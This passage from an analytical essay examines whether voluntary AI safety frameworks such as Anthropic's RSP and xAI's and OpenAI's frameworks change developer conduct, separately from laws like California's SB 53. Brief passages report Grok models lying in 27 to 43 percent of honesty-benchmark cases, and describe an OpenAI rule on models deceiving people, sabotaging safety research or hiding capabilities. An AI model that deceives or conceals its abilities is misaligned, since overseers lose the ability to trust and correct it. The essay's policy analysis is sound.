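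The texts alone can't show why developers chose these points. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should first state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then derive their thresholds from it. If a developer doesn't do this, it defines acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders then have a hard time examining its standard, since a threshold chosen for convenience could be worded the same way as one based on danger.

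### Goals that nobody knew how to reach

Karnofsky's account of where the early thresholds came from counts against the objection, at least for ASL-4. When he and METR worked on the idea in 2023, they based the required safeguards on abstract views of what would make the risk low, not on what a company could achieve.

He had assumed companies would push back against impossible requirements. He also thought some goals that seemed impossible might turn out to be feasible, and that agreement on the rest would be a useful start even if companies had to "figure something out" later.

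Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the old RSP's security standard for the most capable models without something like a pause. The threshold was therefore far below the capability level at which Anthropic would have acted anyway, if it would have acted at all. Anthropic also says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that only wanted to write down its existing plans would have chosen the easy definitions.

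Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause before it would have had to pause, so these thresholds had less effect than their position suggested. A threshold far below the capability level at which a developer already planned to act should in theory have a large effect, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to rewrite the rule. A threshold slightly below that level might achieve more because the developer is more likely to keep it.

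Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as he runs a faster five kilometres when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. He considers resistance to jailbreaks such a goal, although he says it became clear only in hindsight that it was achievable.

### Goals chosen because they looked achievable

According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic drafted its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, it asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. This makes the goals more realistic, but also closer to what the company might have done anyway.

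One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal in February with "moderate confidence" and already had a technical approach in mind. Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months before the target date of 1 January 2027.

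That does not show the goal was too easy, because research can go better than expected. But Anthropic would have had good reasons to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks even if it had not announced a date. If it goes on to meet nearly every goal in which it says it has only moderate confidence, it is probably choosing easier goals than it admits.

The objection applies even more strongly to the thresholds in the 2026 RSP. Next to each threshold, Anthropic lists its own planned measures, with a footnote that the list does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". It lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The planned and required actions are therefore the same by design for much of Anthropic's own conduct.

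The threshold for AI research does add one firm requirement. An outside expert must review the full Risk Report if it covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky thought this requirement should ideally have started at a somewhat lower level of capability, and said it was set higher partly for lack of time. METR reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's August 2026 report before the company declared that it had reached the threshold.

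This could be another rule written after the action was already planned. But Karnofsky says the distant requirement was meant to push Anthropic to gain experience with outside reviews early. If it worked, it changed what Anthropic did before any model reached the threshold.

### Has the model crossed?

Even a well-placed threshold does little to constrain a developer if the developer can decide freely whether a model has reached it. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models easily pass some tests but longer studies are inconclusive. Those studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

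Anthropic has also given itself more room for judgment. In October 2024, it stopped requiring tests specified in advance, saying they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Instead, it had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science was not good enough to determine how large the buffer should be. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders could no longer tell what Anthropic had to do by comparing a score with a limit.

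In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its second biological threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of weapon, to cover models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new version describes a more specific ability but a smaller disaster, one at least comparable to COVID-19 rather than far worse. It is therefore hard to say whether a model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

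When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 against this threshold, expert teams used the model to produce research plans, which graders then scored. No plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below the threshold but complained that nobody knew what score would have put it above. He called such judgments a matter of "vibes", though he thought most of them were good.

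### A doubling that is hard to measure

Anthropic's AI research threshold is still ambiguous even though it includes a number. Its models reach the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so the gain at twice the speed would be 81-fold.

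Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 to specify that progress itself must double, not the productivity of researchers, which would probably double sooner. In July it excluded cases where AI only kept progress from slowing. Each change ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold earlier. The company says it was clarifying what it had meant, and that the threshold has proved difficult to define.

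Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, close to the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

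On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

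Others thought the evidence was already sufficient. METR had just estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. But METR's estimate included an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, and the range is too wide to show whether the speedup is above or below twofold.

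Anthropic's next step also shows how hard it is to tell whether a threshold changed a developer's plans. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had raised its own standards and was not responding to an incident. The RSP requires a delay at this threshold only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. The determination may have helped persuade managers to wait, or they may have wanted to wait anyway.

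### Pressure to stay below the line

Under the old RSP, Anthropic made these judgments knowing that they could lead to a pause. Karnofsky thought that declaring a model over one of the highest thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

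Both claims served his interests. The pressure was one of his arguments for changing the policy, and the absence of bad decisions reflects well on his employer and his own work. Still, the pressure is easy to believe, since any company would rather not find that it has to stop. METR's later review partly checks the claim about decisions. METR thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, but most of METR's relevant researchers leaned towards the same conclusion about the threshold as Anthropic.

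This pressure can weaken a threshold without anyone rewriting it. In the earlier example, a threshold of 50 brought the safeguard forward by two months. If staff demand so much evidence that they don't acknowledge the model has crossed the threshold until it reaches 58, the gain shrinks to less than two weeks. The pressure should be greatest where crossing a threshold has the most burdensome consequences, so the strictest rules may be weakened the most.

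Anthropic's decisions fit this pattern loosely. It activated ASL-3, which it could manage, without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. It removed the implied pause before it declared that it had met the AI research threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once admitting it no longer had such drastic consequences. But Anthropic's research had also sped up by November, which could explain the declaration, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose important risks. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that Anthropic published the determination mainly because of the filing.

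### Looking for scores just below the line

With enough data, outsiders could check for this pressure without knowing anyone's intentions. Tax researchers look for people who report incomes just below the level at which a higher rate begins. If nobody is adjusting their income, similar numbers of people should report incomes just above and just below that level. Bunching is when unusually many people report incomes just below it and unusually few just above.

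Suppose outsiders collected the results of many comparable tests and expected about ten in each band of scores. If they found 17 in the band just below the threshold and three in the band just above, they would suspect that developers were choosing easier tests or explaining away high scores. But the same pattern could also appear if developers had removed dangerous material from the training data to keep their models below the threshold, in which case the framework would have made the models safer.

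Very few public results are this close to a numerical threshold. In the planning trial for Opus 4, the uplift was 2.53 against a limit of 2.8, and METR's figure for AI research was 1.97 against a threshold of 2. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, both would fall below a quarter of the time. Five independent results would all fall below only 1 time in 32.

Neither of these results is good evidence of manipulation. Anthropic activated ASL-3 despite the result of 2.53, and METR, rather than the developer, calculated the 1.97. Even five results might not be enough, because successive models from one company are not independent, and when capabilities rise in small steps, some model will always be the last one below the threshold. Many of Anthropic's judgments since October 2024 also have no fixed score that results could cluster below.

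## Do developers with frameworks behave differently from those without?

It is hard to tell from a developer's thresholds what it would have done without them, so it helps to look at developers that have none. If frameworks matter, adopters should test, publish and filter more than similar non-adopters. On the public record they mostly do, but similar non-adopters are hard to find.

### Who belongs in which group?

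Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks early, and Meta and xAI followed in 2025. All five still had one in 2026. Another group is the six Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI, that have no framework on METR's list. METR's December 2025 count excludes frameworks published since, and a company may also have one that outsiders can't see. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

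DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, made no commitments at Seoul. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and 14 other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. They agreed to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which adds a commitment to assess misuse "in frontier fields" more closely.

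These commitments contain much of what the White House obtained in 2023, and neither set of promises is a safety framework. DeepSeek is therefore a non-adopter, even though it has made some commitments.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In the largest comparison of developers' practices, Wang and colleagues studied the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

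Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

These two comparisons are almost the same, so the two gaps shouldn't count as separate evidence. The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored only 37%.

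The July signatories had slightly longer to act on their promises, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the July signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. This is a selection effect. OpenAI, for example, had tested GPT-4 for weapons risks before it signed.

Wang and colleagues' scores can be used to compare companies with and without safety frameworks, although their paper does not make this comparison. Only three of the sixteen companies had published a framework by the end of 2024, and five more did so later. The table gives each group's average score, overall and for two commitments that frameworks also cover.

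| Group | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a framework: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 80% | 89% | 56% |
| Published one later: Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 60% | 47% | 20% |
| Promised one at Seoul, none published: IBM, Inflection | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | 11% | 17% |

The later adopters are the most informative group because they scored 23 points more than the companies in the bottom row before any of them had published a framework. Most or all of that difference therefore had some other cause, and crediting frameworks with the whole gap between the same companies in 2026 would overstate their effect.

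Four of the five had promised a framework at Seoul seven months earlier, so they may have been improving in preparation. But IBM and Inflection had made the same promise, and there was no public evidence that either had done red-teaming. With only two companies, that could be a coincidence, though it doesn't suggest that the promise alone had much effect.

The early adopters scored another 20 points above the later ones. That gap probably reflects both their frameworks and differences that existed before them. All three were already among the leading developers before they adopted a framework, and Anthropic was planning capability thresholds before it wrote the RSP. The study has scores for only one date, so it can't support a difference-in-differences estimate.

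Scores also vary widely within each group. IBM scored 53%, ahead of two companies that later published frameworks, NVIDIA (50%) and Cohere (43%). The frameworks themselves also differ in how thorough they are. Stelling and colleagues scored them on whether they provide for a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

### Disclosure is not conduct

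Wang and colleagues scored what companies made public, so a developer that tested its models thoroughly and published nothing would score the same as one that ran no tests. Publishing a framework can itself raise a company's score. Anthropic earned a point for detecting insider threats because it described such a program in its security standard.

Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they didn't make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

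The study also gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the text, including the text of the conference proceedings version. Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores, which produces an average of 22.9%. If it had zero, the average would be 17% and eleven companies would have scored zero, as in the abstract. The researchers most likely raised Palantir's score and forgot to update the abstract, so 22.9% is the better figure.

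The study scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments. Without scores for companies that refused to sign, it can't show what the commitments achieved.

### What the adopters do differently

More recent safety reports allow a rough comparison of conduct, though they still depend on what developers choose to publish.

The early adopters run the most demanding tests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* covers the evaluations the RSP requires and tests of honesty, sabotage and safeguards. Anthropic also ran the planning trial for Claude Opus 4, whereas xAI relies mainly on public benchmarks, which are much cheaper to run and often multiple-choice. DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking, according to Zhang and colleagues, but did not publish the results.

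Outside testing differs in a similar way. Anthropic lets METR review its risk reports and publish what it finds, and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Astra. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says that outsiders tested an early version of the model, focusing on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception, but it does not name them or include their findings.

Biology filters are now common among developers with frameworks, but they vary in strength. Anthropic's classifiers screen both the user's request and Claude's answer. xAI had a filter on requests about restricted chemistry and biology. In April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced real-time monitoring on Opus 4, xAI still listed such monitoring as something to explore.

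Whether a developer publishes a system card at release is less closely tied to whether it has a framework. OpenAI's collection of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, includes cards for image generators and updates to cards for models it has already released. But while both companies had frameworks, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google took months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

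### xAI before and after its framework

xAI is the most useful single case because outsiders can follow it through the change. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a revised version in August. In between, it released Grok 4.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, complained that xAI had released the model "without any documentation of their safety testing", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. xAI may well have tested the model, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

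xAI dated its model card for Grok 4 20 August, about six weeks after the release. Later models followed an uneven pattern:

| Model | Date of the model card | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About six weeks after release | Tests similar to those for Grok 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Launch day | Tests in line with the framework; biology and chemistry filters |
| Grok 4.20, 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Tests under the framework; filters; unnamed outside testers |
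| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Six days after launch | Biology, hacking and refusal tests |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Launch day | Tests on the same subjects; some results corrected five days later |

Before August 2025, xAI had a draft framework and had published no safety tests for its best model. Afterwards it published tests of every model in the table, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's approach as "in line with" its framework. Staff organized the report around the framework's categories, as we would expect if the framework had shaped the tests. But they could also have arranged existing tests under the new headings.

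Publishing a draft framework in February 2025 was not enough to stop xAI from releasing a model without a system card. METR already counted the company as an adopter that March, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a system card four months later. The revised framework may have changed this practice, but so may the criticism in July, when critics specifically cited the missing documentation.

By 2026, a legal requirement could also explain xAI's behavior. Longterm Wiki's *xAI* describes the company's later framework as published to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Grok also became more capable over the period, which gave xAI more reason to test it.

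Grok 4.5 weakens the case for any of these explanations. xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, launched it on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast, a trade publication, complained that there was no model card or safety benchmark. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed six days later. The company was late even though it had a framework, had a law to follow and had already been through the Grok 4 affair.

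The new card also had a different emphasis. The company said the card's primary purpose was to detail what the model can do, "to inform where this model is most useful". In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI had begun with safety and described its weapons tests as an assessment under its framework. In the introduction and biology section of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI mentions neither the framework nor outside safety testers.

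SpaceXAI kept testing for biological risk. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5%, up from 54% for Grok 4.20. Human experts average 22%. SpaceXAI called Grok 4.5's knowledge "sub-threshold" but did not give the threshold next to the results, so readers can't check how close the model came to it.

The company also seems to have become prompter in publishing its model cards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the company released the model. Five days later, the company corrected several results, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. Publishing on time and correcting mistakes is better than publishing nothing, but the corrections suggest that the company was in a hurry.

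### A threshold that Grok already met

xAI's honesty threshold requires a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK. In the same documents, xAI reports that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 27%.

Grok 4 was therefore already within the limit when xAI published its revised framework. The company may have trained Grok 4 with the limit in mind, since it had a draft framework by then. But the need to meet the limit can't explain the later fall from 43% to 27%, because xAI had already met it. xAI thinks the improvement may have come from Grok getting better at following instructions.

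xAI explained its biology filter differently. It wrote that Grok 4.20 matched or outperformed human baselines on questions about dangerous knowledge and laboratory procedures, and that it had added filters "in response to these results". That explanation fits a framework, in which test results lead to safeguards. It fits equally well with a company that saw worrying scores and reacted. xAI was already using such filters with Grok 4.1, so the Grok 4.20 results can't be the original reason for them.

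xAI argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk from hacking because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". By this reasoning, a developer needs new safeguards only if its model is more capable than its rivals' models.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Anthropic supports its claim to have influenced rivals by noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks "within a few months" of the RSP and that some companies later built similar biology filters.

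The dates fit the first claim, although eight months is long for "a few". OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. But the idea came from METR, not Anthropic, and governments were asking developers for safety commitments throughout this period. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published frameworks in 2024 even if Anthropic had not gone first. Anthropic offers no testimony or documents from inside either company, and it has an interest in being credited.

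Anthropic probably still had some influence. A company that publishes a policy shows its competitors that one is feasible and makes those without one look careless. Barak's criticism of xAI is an example of this pressure, though he complained about a missing system card, not a missing framework.

The claim about filters is harder to assess. OpenAI introduced its biology monitor in April 2025, a month before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, so OpenAI can't have copied the finished safeguard. It could have drawn on the Constitutional Classifiers paper, published that January, but it also had its own experience with misuse classifiers.

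xAI's documents show more clearly how safety practices spread. For Grok 4.20, xAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests with methods similar to OpenAI's, and cites the papers. It based its tool for auditing the model's behavior on Petri, which Anthropic had published, and measured persuasion with a game designed at OpenAI. xAI may have needed no encouragement from anyone's framework to use them, because published research makes safety work cheaper for every developer.

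If frameworks helped get that research funded, xAI's practices in 2026 partly reflect other companies' frameworks, and comparing Anthropic with xAI would understate the RSP's total effect. Selection biases the comparison in the opposite direction. We don't know how large either bias is, so we can't tell whether the observed gap overstates or understates that effect.

### Capable, Chinese and open

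A more careful comparison would match each adopter with a non-adopter that operates in the same country, has equally capable models and releases them in the same way, but no such pair seems to exist.

Capability used to be the most obvious difference between developers with frameworks and those without, but by mid-2026 it explained less of how they behaved. On DeepSWE, Datacurve's test of long programming tasks, SpaceXAI reports 69% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Grok 4.6 scored at most 67%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 74%. Moonshot is not among METR's twelve adopters, but its model scored slightly higher than an adopter's model, Grok 4.6.

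Programming ability only roughly predicts skill in biology, though it is more relevant to hacking. If Kimi K3 is about as dangerous as Grok 4.6, lower capability is no longer a good reason for Moonshot not to have a framework.

But Moonshot and xAI also operate under different governments. Chinese regulators require providers of public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues found that these rules mainly address harmful content and information security, not catastrophes. One national standard covers 31 types of risk, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices. A Chinese developer may therefore have a large safety staff that spends most of its time on subjects Western frameworks do not cover.

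Chinese developers may also show regulators results that they don't publish. A study like Wang and colleagues' would not count DeepSeek's unpublished tests, even if regulators had read them closely.

Comparing developers within China would avoid some of this. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. If some Chinese companies adopt it and others don't, researchers could compare them under the same laws, though the companies would still choose whether to adopt it.

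Finally, open weights complicate the comparison. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't operate a filter or cut anyone off. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless once they are public. A study that counted missing filters and weak security against DeepSeek would mostly measure its decision to publish the weights. That decision can itself be dangerous, but a company might make it with or without a framework.

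A fairer comparison would cover only what a developer can do before it releases the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best match for DeepSeek. OpenAI published the results of its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, whereas DeepSeek reportedly tested for some of the same dangers but published no results. The clearest difference is therefore in what they disclosed. Without DeepSeek's results, we can't tell whether OpenAI's tests were also more thorough.

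## Can the effect of voluntary frameworks be separated from that of the law?

The laws that apply to developers differ by country and have changed since the first frameworks appeared. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of them filters questions about weapons today, it may be doing so to keep a voluntary commitment or to obey the law.

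### Who has to do what

In the table, "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model.

| Law | In force | Who it covers | What developers must disclose | Is breaking one's own framework unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Companies training, or planning to train, models with over 10^26 operations | Safety test results, to the federal government | No |
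| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Under the code, a framework and model reports, to the AI Office | Not in itself, but it could be evidence of a breach |
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | A framework and a report on each new model, to the public | Yes |

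The EU's code is optional, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its mandatory duties under the AI Act.

California's law is the most explicit about frameworks. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that does not comply, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Smaller companies with a model above the computing threshold have fewer duties, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

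However, the developer still sets its own thresholds and decides what else its framework says.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes duties much like those in California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that SB 53 mirrored the bill New York's legislature had already approved. Illinois legislators have also considered a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 315.

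From 2026, SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to have a safety framework. Researchers would most like to compare large developers that have frameworks with similar developers that don't, but the only developers that can lawfully go without one are smaller companies and those the law doesn't cover.

### Before and after each date

Anthropic published its first RSP on 19 September 2023, 41 days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. No other developer had a framework before the order, and six weeks is too short to learn much from Anthropic's.

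The order required companies to give the government their red-teaming results, including those on biological weapons and hacking. If a developer tested more thoroughly in 2024, it may have done so because officials would see the results. But the order set no capability threshold for release and did not require companies to add a filter, so it is a better explanation for changes in testing than for changes in safeguards.

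President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the order had been the main reason for careful testing, testing should have got worse afterwards. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to do their work. But OpenAI's staff had complained of the same kind of rush over GPT-4o in May 2024, when the order was in force, so the revocation probably wasn't the main cause of the short testing times.

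The best period for studying voluntary frameworks runs from that January to 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began. For just over six months, neither the order nor the EU's duties nor SB 53 applied. During that time, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology.

Developers could still anticipate the law's requirements. The EU's AI Act had been law since August 2024, two months before Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, and officials spent the months after it took effect drafting the code of practice with comments from developers. A company that expected to have to manage weapons risks from August 2025 had a reason to have safeguards ready that May.

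The prospect of regulation could help explain why Anthropic was working on safeguards, but the RSP better explains which model received them. Nothing in the AI Act required Anthropic to put a biology filter on Opus 4 and leave it off Sonnet 4. Anthropic drew that distinction by applying the RSP's threshold.

Separating the two effects is even harder for xAI. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the enactment of California's law to 29 September 2025, 94 days before it took effect. Between those dates, xAI published its model card for Grok 4.1 on launch day, after leaving Grok 4 without one for six weeks. xAI may have been preparing for SB 53. At the end of July, about three weeks before it published its revised framework, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code. The framework could therefore be partly a result of the law.

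Developers may also have expected some laws to be blocked. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* mentions a 2025 executive order that aimed to block state AI safety laws. Trump signed it that December, weeks before SB 53 took effect. A company that thought he would succeed had a reason to delay preparing for those laws. Researchers therefore can't assume that anticipating a law always made developers more careful before it took effect.

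### Companies just above and below the limit

A developer with $510 million in revenue probably resembles one with $490 million, but only the larger one has to publish a framework under SB 53. If developers just above the limit test their models more thoroughly than those just below it, the law is a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. With r for revenue in millions of dollars and Y for the thoroughness of testing, it estimates

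(average Y as r approaches 500 from above) − (average Y as r approaches 500 from below).

Comparing companies above and below the law's limit measures the effect of the law, not of voluntary frameworks, but it could still help separate the two. If companies below the limit published frameworks anyway and tested as thoroughly as those above it, the law would seem to add little to what developers do voluntarily.

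The design needs many companies close to the limit, and there may be none. Probably few companies can afford to train a model with over 10^26 operations while earning slightly less than $500 million a year. A developer could also keep a training run just below the computing limit to avoid the law, so the companies on either side of it would no longer be alike.

The bill's history allows another comparison. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53, partly to answer its opponents. For part of 2025, a developer earning $300 million therefore had reason to expect that the law would cover it. If such companies wrote frameworks and companies earning $50 million didn't, the larger companies may have been preparing for the law. But they would also have more staff and probably better models,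 and there are so few developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

The EU's law also covers some models that California's does not, because it presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing power that California requires. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, falls only under the EU's rules. Mistral AI had published no framework after Seoul, but it later signed the EU's code, which requires one for any model above the EU's limit. The law may therefore have led some developers to adopt frameworks when a voluntary promise had not.

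### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic is the clearest case for comparing voluntary and legal commitments within one company, because it has both an RSP and a Frontier Compliance Framework. GovAI describes the compliance framework as the document Anthropic uses to meet its statutory obligations. Zhu dates the first version of that framework to December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

If Anthropic followed only the commitments that the law requires, the RSP would probably have little effect of its own. The table lists some of the RSP's commitments and shows whether California law would require them anyway.

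| RSP commitment | Does California require it? |
|---|---|
| An anonymous channel for staff to report problems | Yes, for reports about catastrophic risk |
| A Risk Report every three to six months | Partly; the state receives quarterly summaries |
| Outside review each year of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | No |
| A public list of safety goals with target dates | No |
| ASL-3 safeguards for models above its chemical and biological thresholds | No fixed standard |

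Anthropic has kept at least some commitments that California does not require. For example, it met its goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. It also let METR review the AI research section of its August 2026 Risk Report before the RSP required an outside review. SB 53 can't easily explain either action, because legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill. The RSP might explain both, although Anthropic may simply have found the work useful.

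The Risk Reports are a more mixed case. GovAI finds their contents broadly consistent with what California and the EU's code already expect companies to report, so Anthropic would have had to write much of this material for officials anyway. The RSP deserves more credit for making an overall assessment public, including the reasons for going ahead with a model.

The effects of voluntary frameworks and the law are also hard to separate for whistleblowing. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for staff to report breaches of the RSP, a month after SB 53 began to protect employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic said the change brought its reporting policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP, but the law could explain it equally well.

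Comparing how often Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises would be misleading, because Anthropic decides which promises go into which document. Suppose it makes ten promises and would keep eight of them with or without a law. If it puts five of those eight in the legal document and the remaining five promises in the RSP, it will keep 100% of its legal promises and 60% of its voluntary ones. The law would appear to make Anthropic more reliable, even though it had no effect on which promises Anthropic kept.

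Outsiders can also follow the voluntary document more easily than the legal one. Anthropic has kept every main version of the RSP on its website since 2023. By July 2026 it had issued four versions of the compliance framework but had withdrawn the first three, so, as Zhu points out, readers can't check Anthropic's list of changes against the earlier texts.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law.

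Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the dispute was about one rule in OpenAI's framework. The rule calls for safeguards to address the risk that models with High cyber capability will deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

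OpenAI replied that the rule applies only if a model can also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. The company clarified the rule only when it released the model, so outsiders had no chance to question its interpretation in advance. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework was ambiguous. In OpenAI's favor, it ran its substitute tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed with the conclusion.

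The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have announced any decision on the complaint since.

This episode gives little reason to credit the law with changing OpenAI's behavior. The law either had nothing to enforce, if OpenAI was right about its framework, or had failed to make OpenAI follow it, if the Midas Project was right. A ruling might have made OpenAI and other developers more careful with later models, but without one they still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous promise.

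### When a promise and a law work together

The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the companies that SB 53 covers. Even a developer with only $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day. The law may matter more because it makes broken promises easier to discover.

In the earlier example, a developer can save $50 million by skipping a safeguard. Bad press would cost it $200 million if it had made no promise about the safeguard and $800 million if it had. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5% without a law and 10% with one, because the law protects employees who speak out. The table shows the expected cost of skipping the safeguard.

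| | No law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | $10 million | $20 million |
| Promise | $40 million | $80 million |

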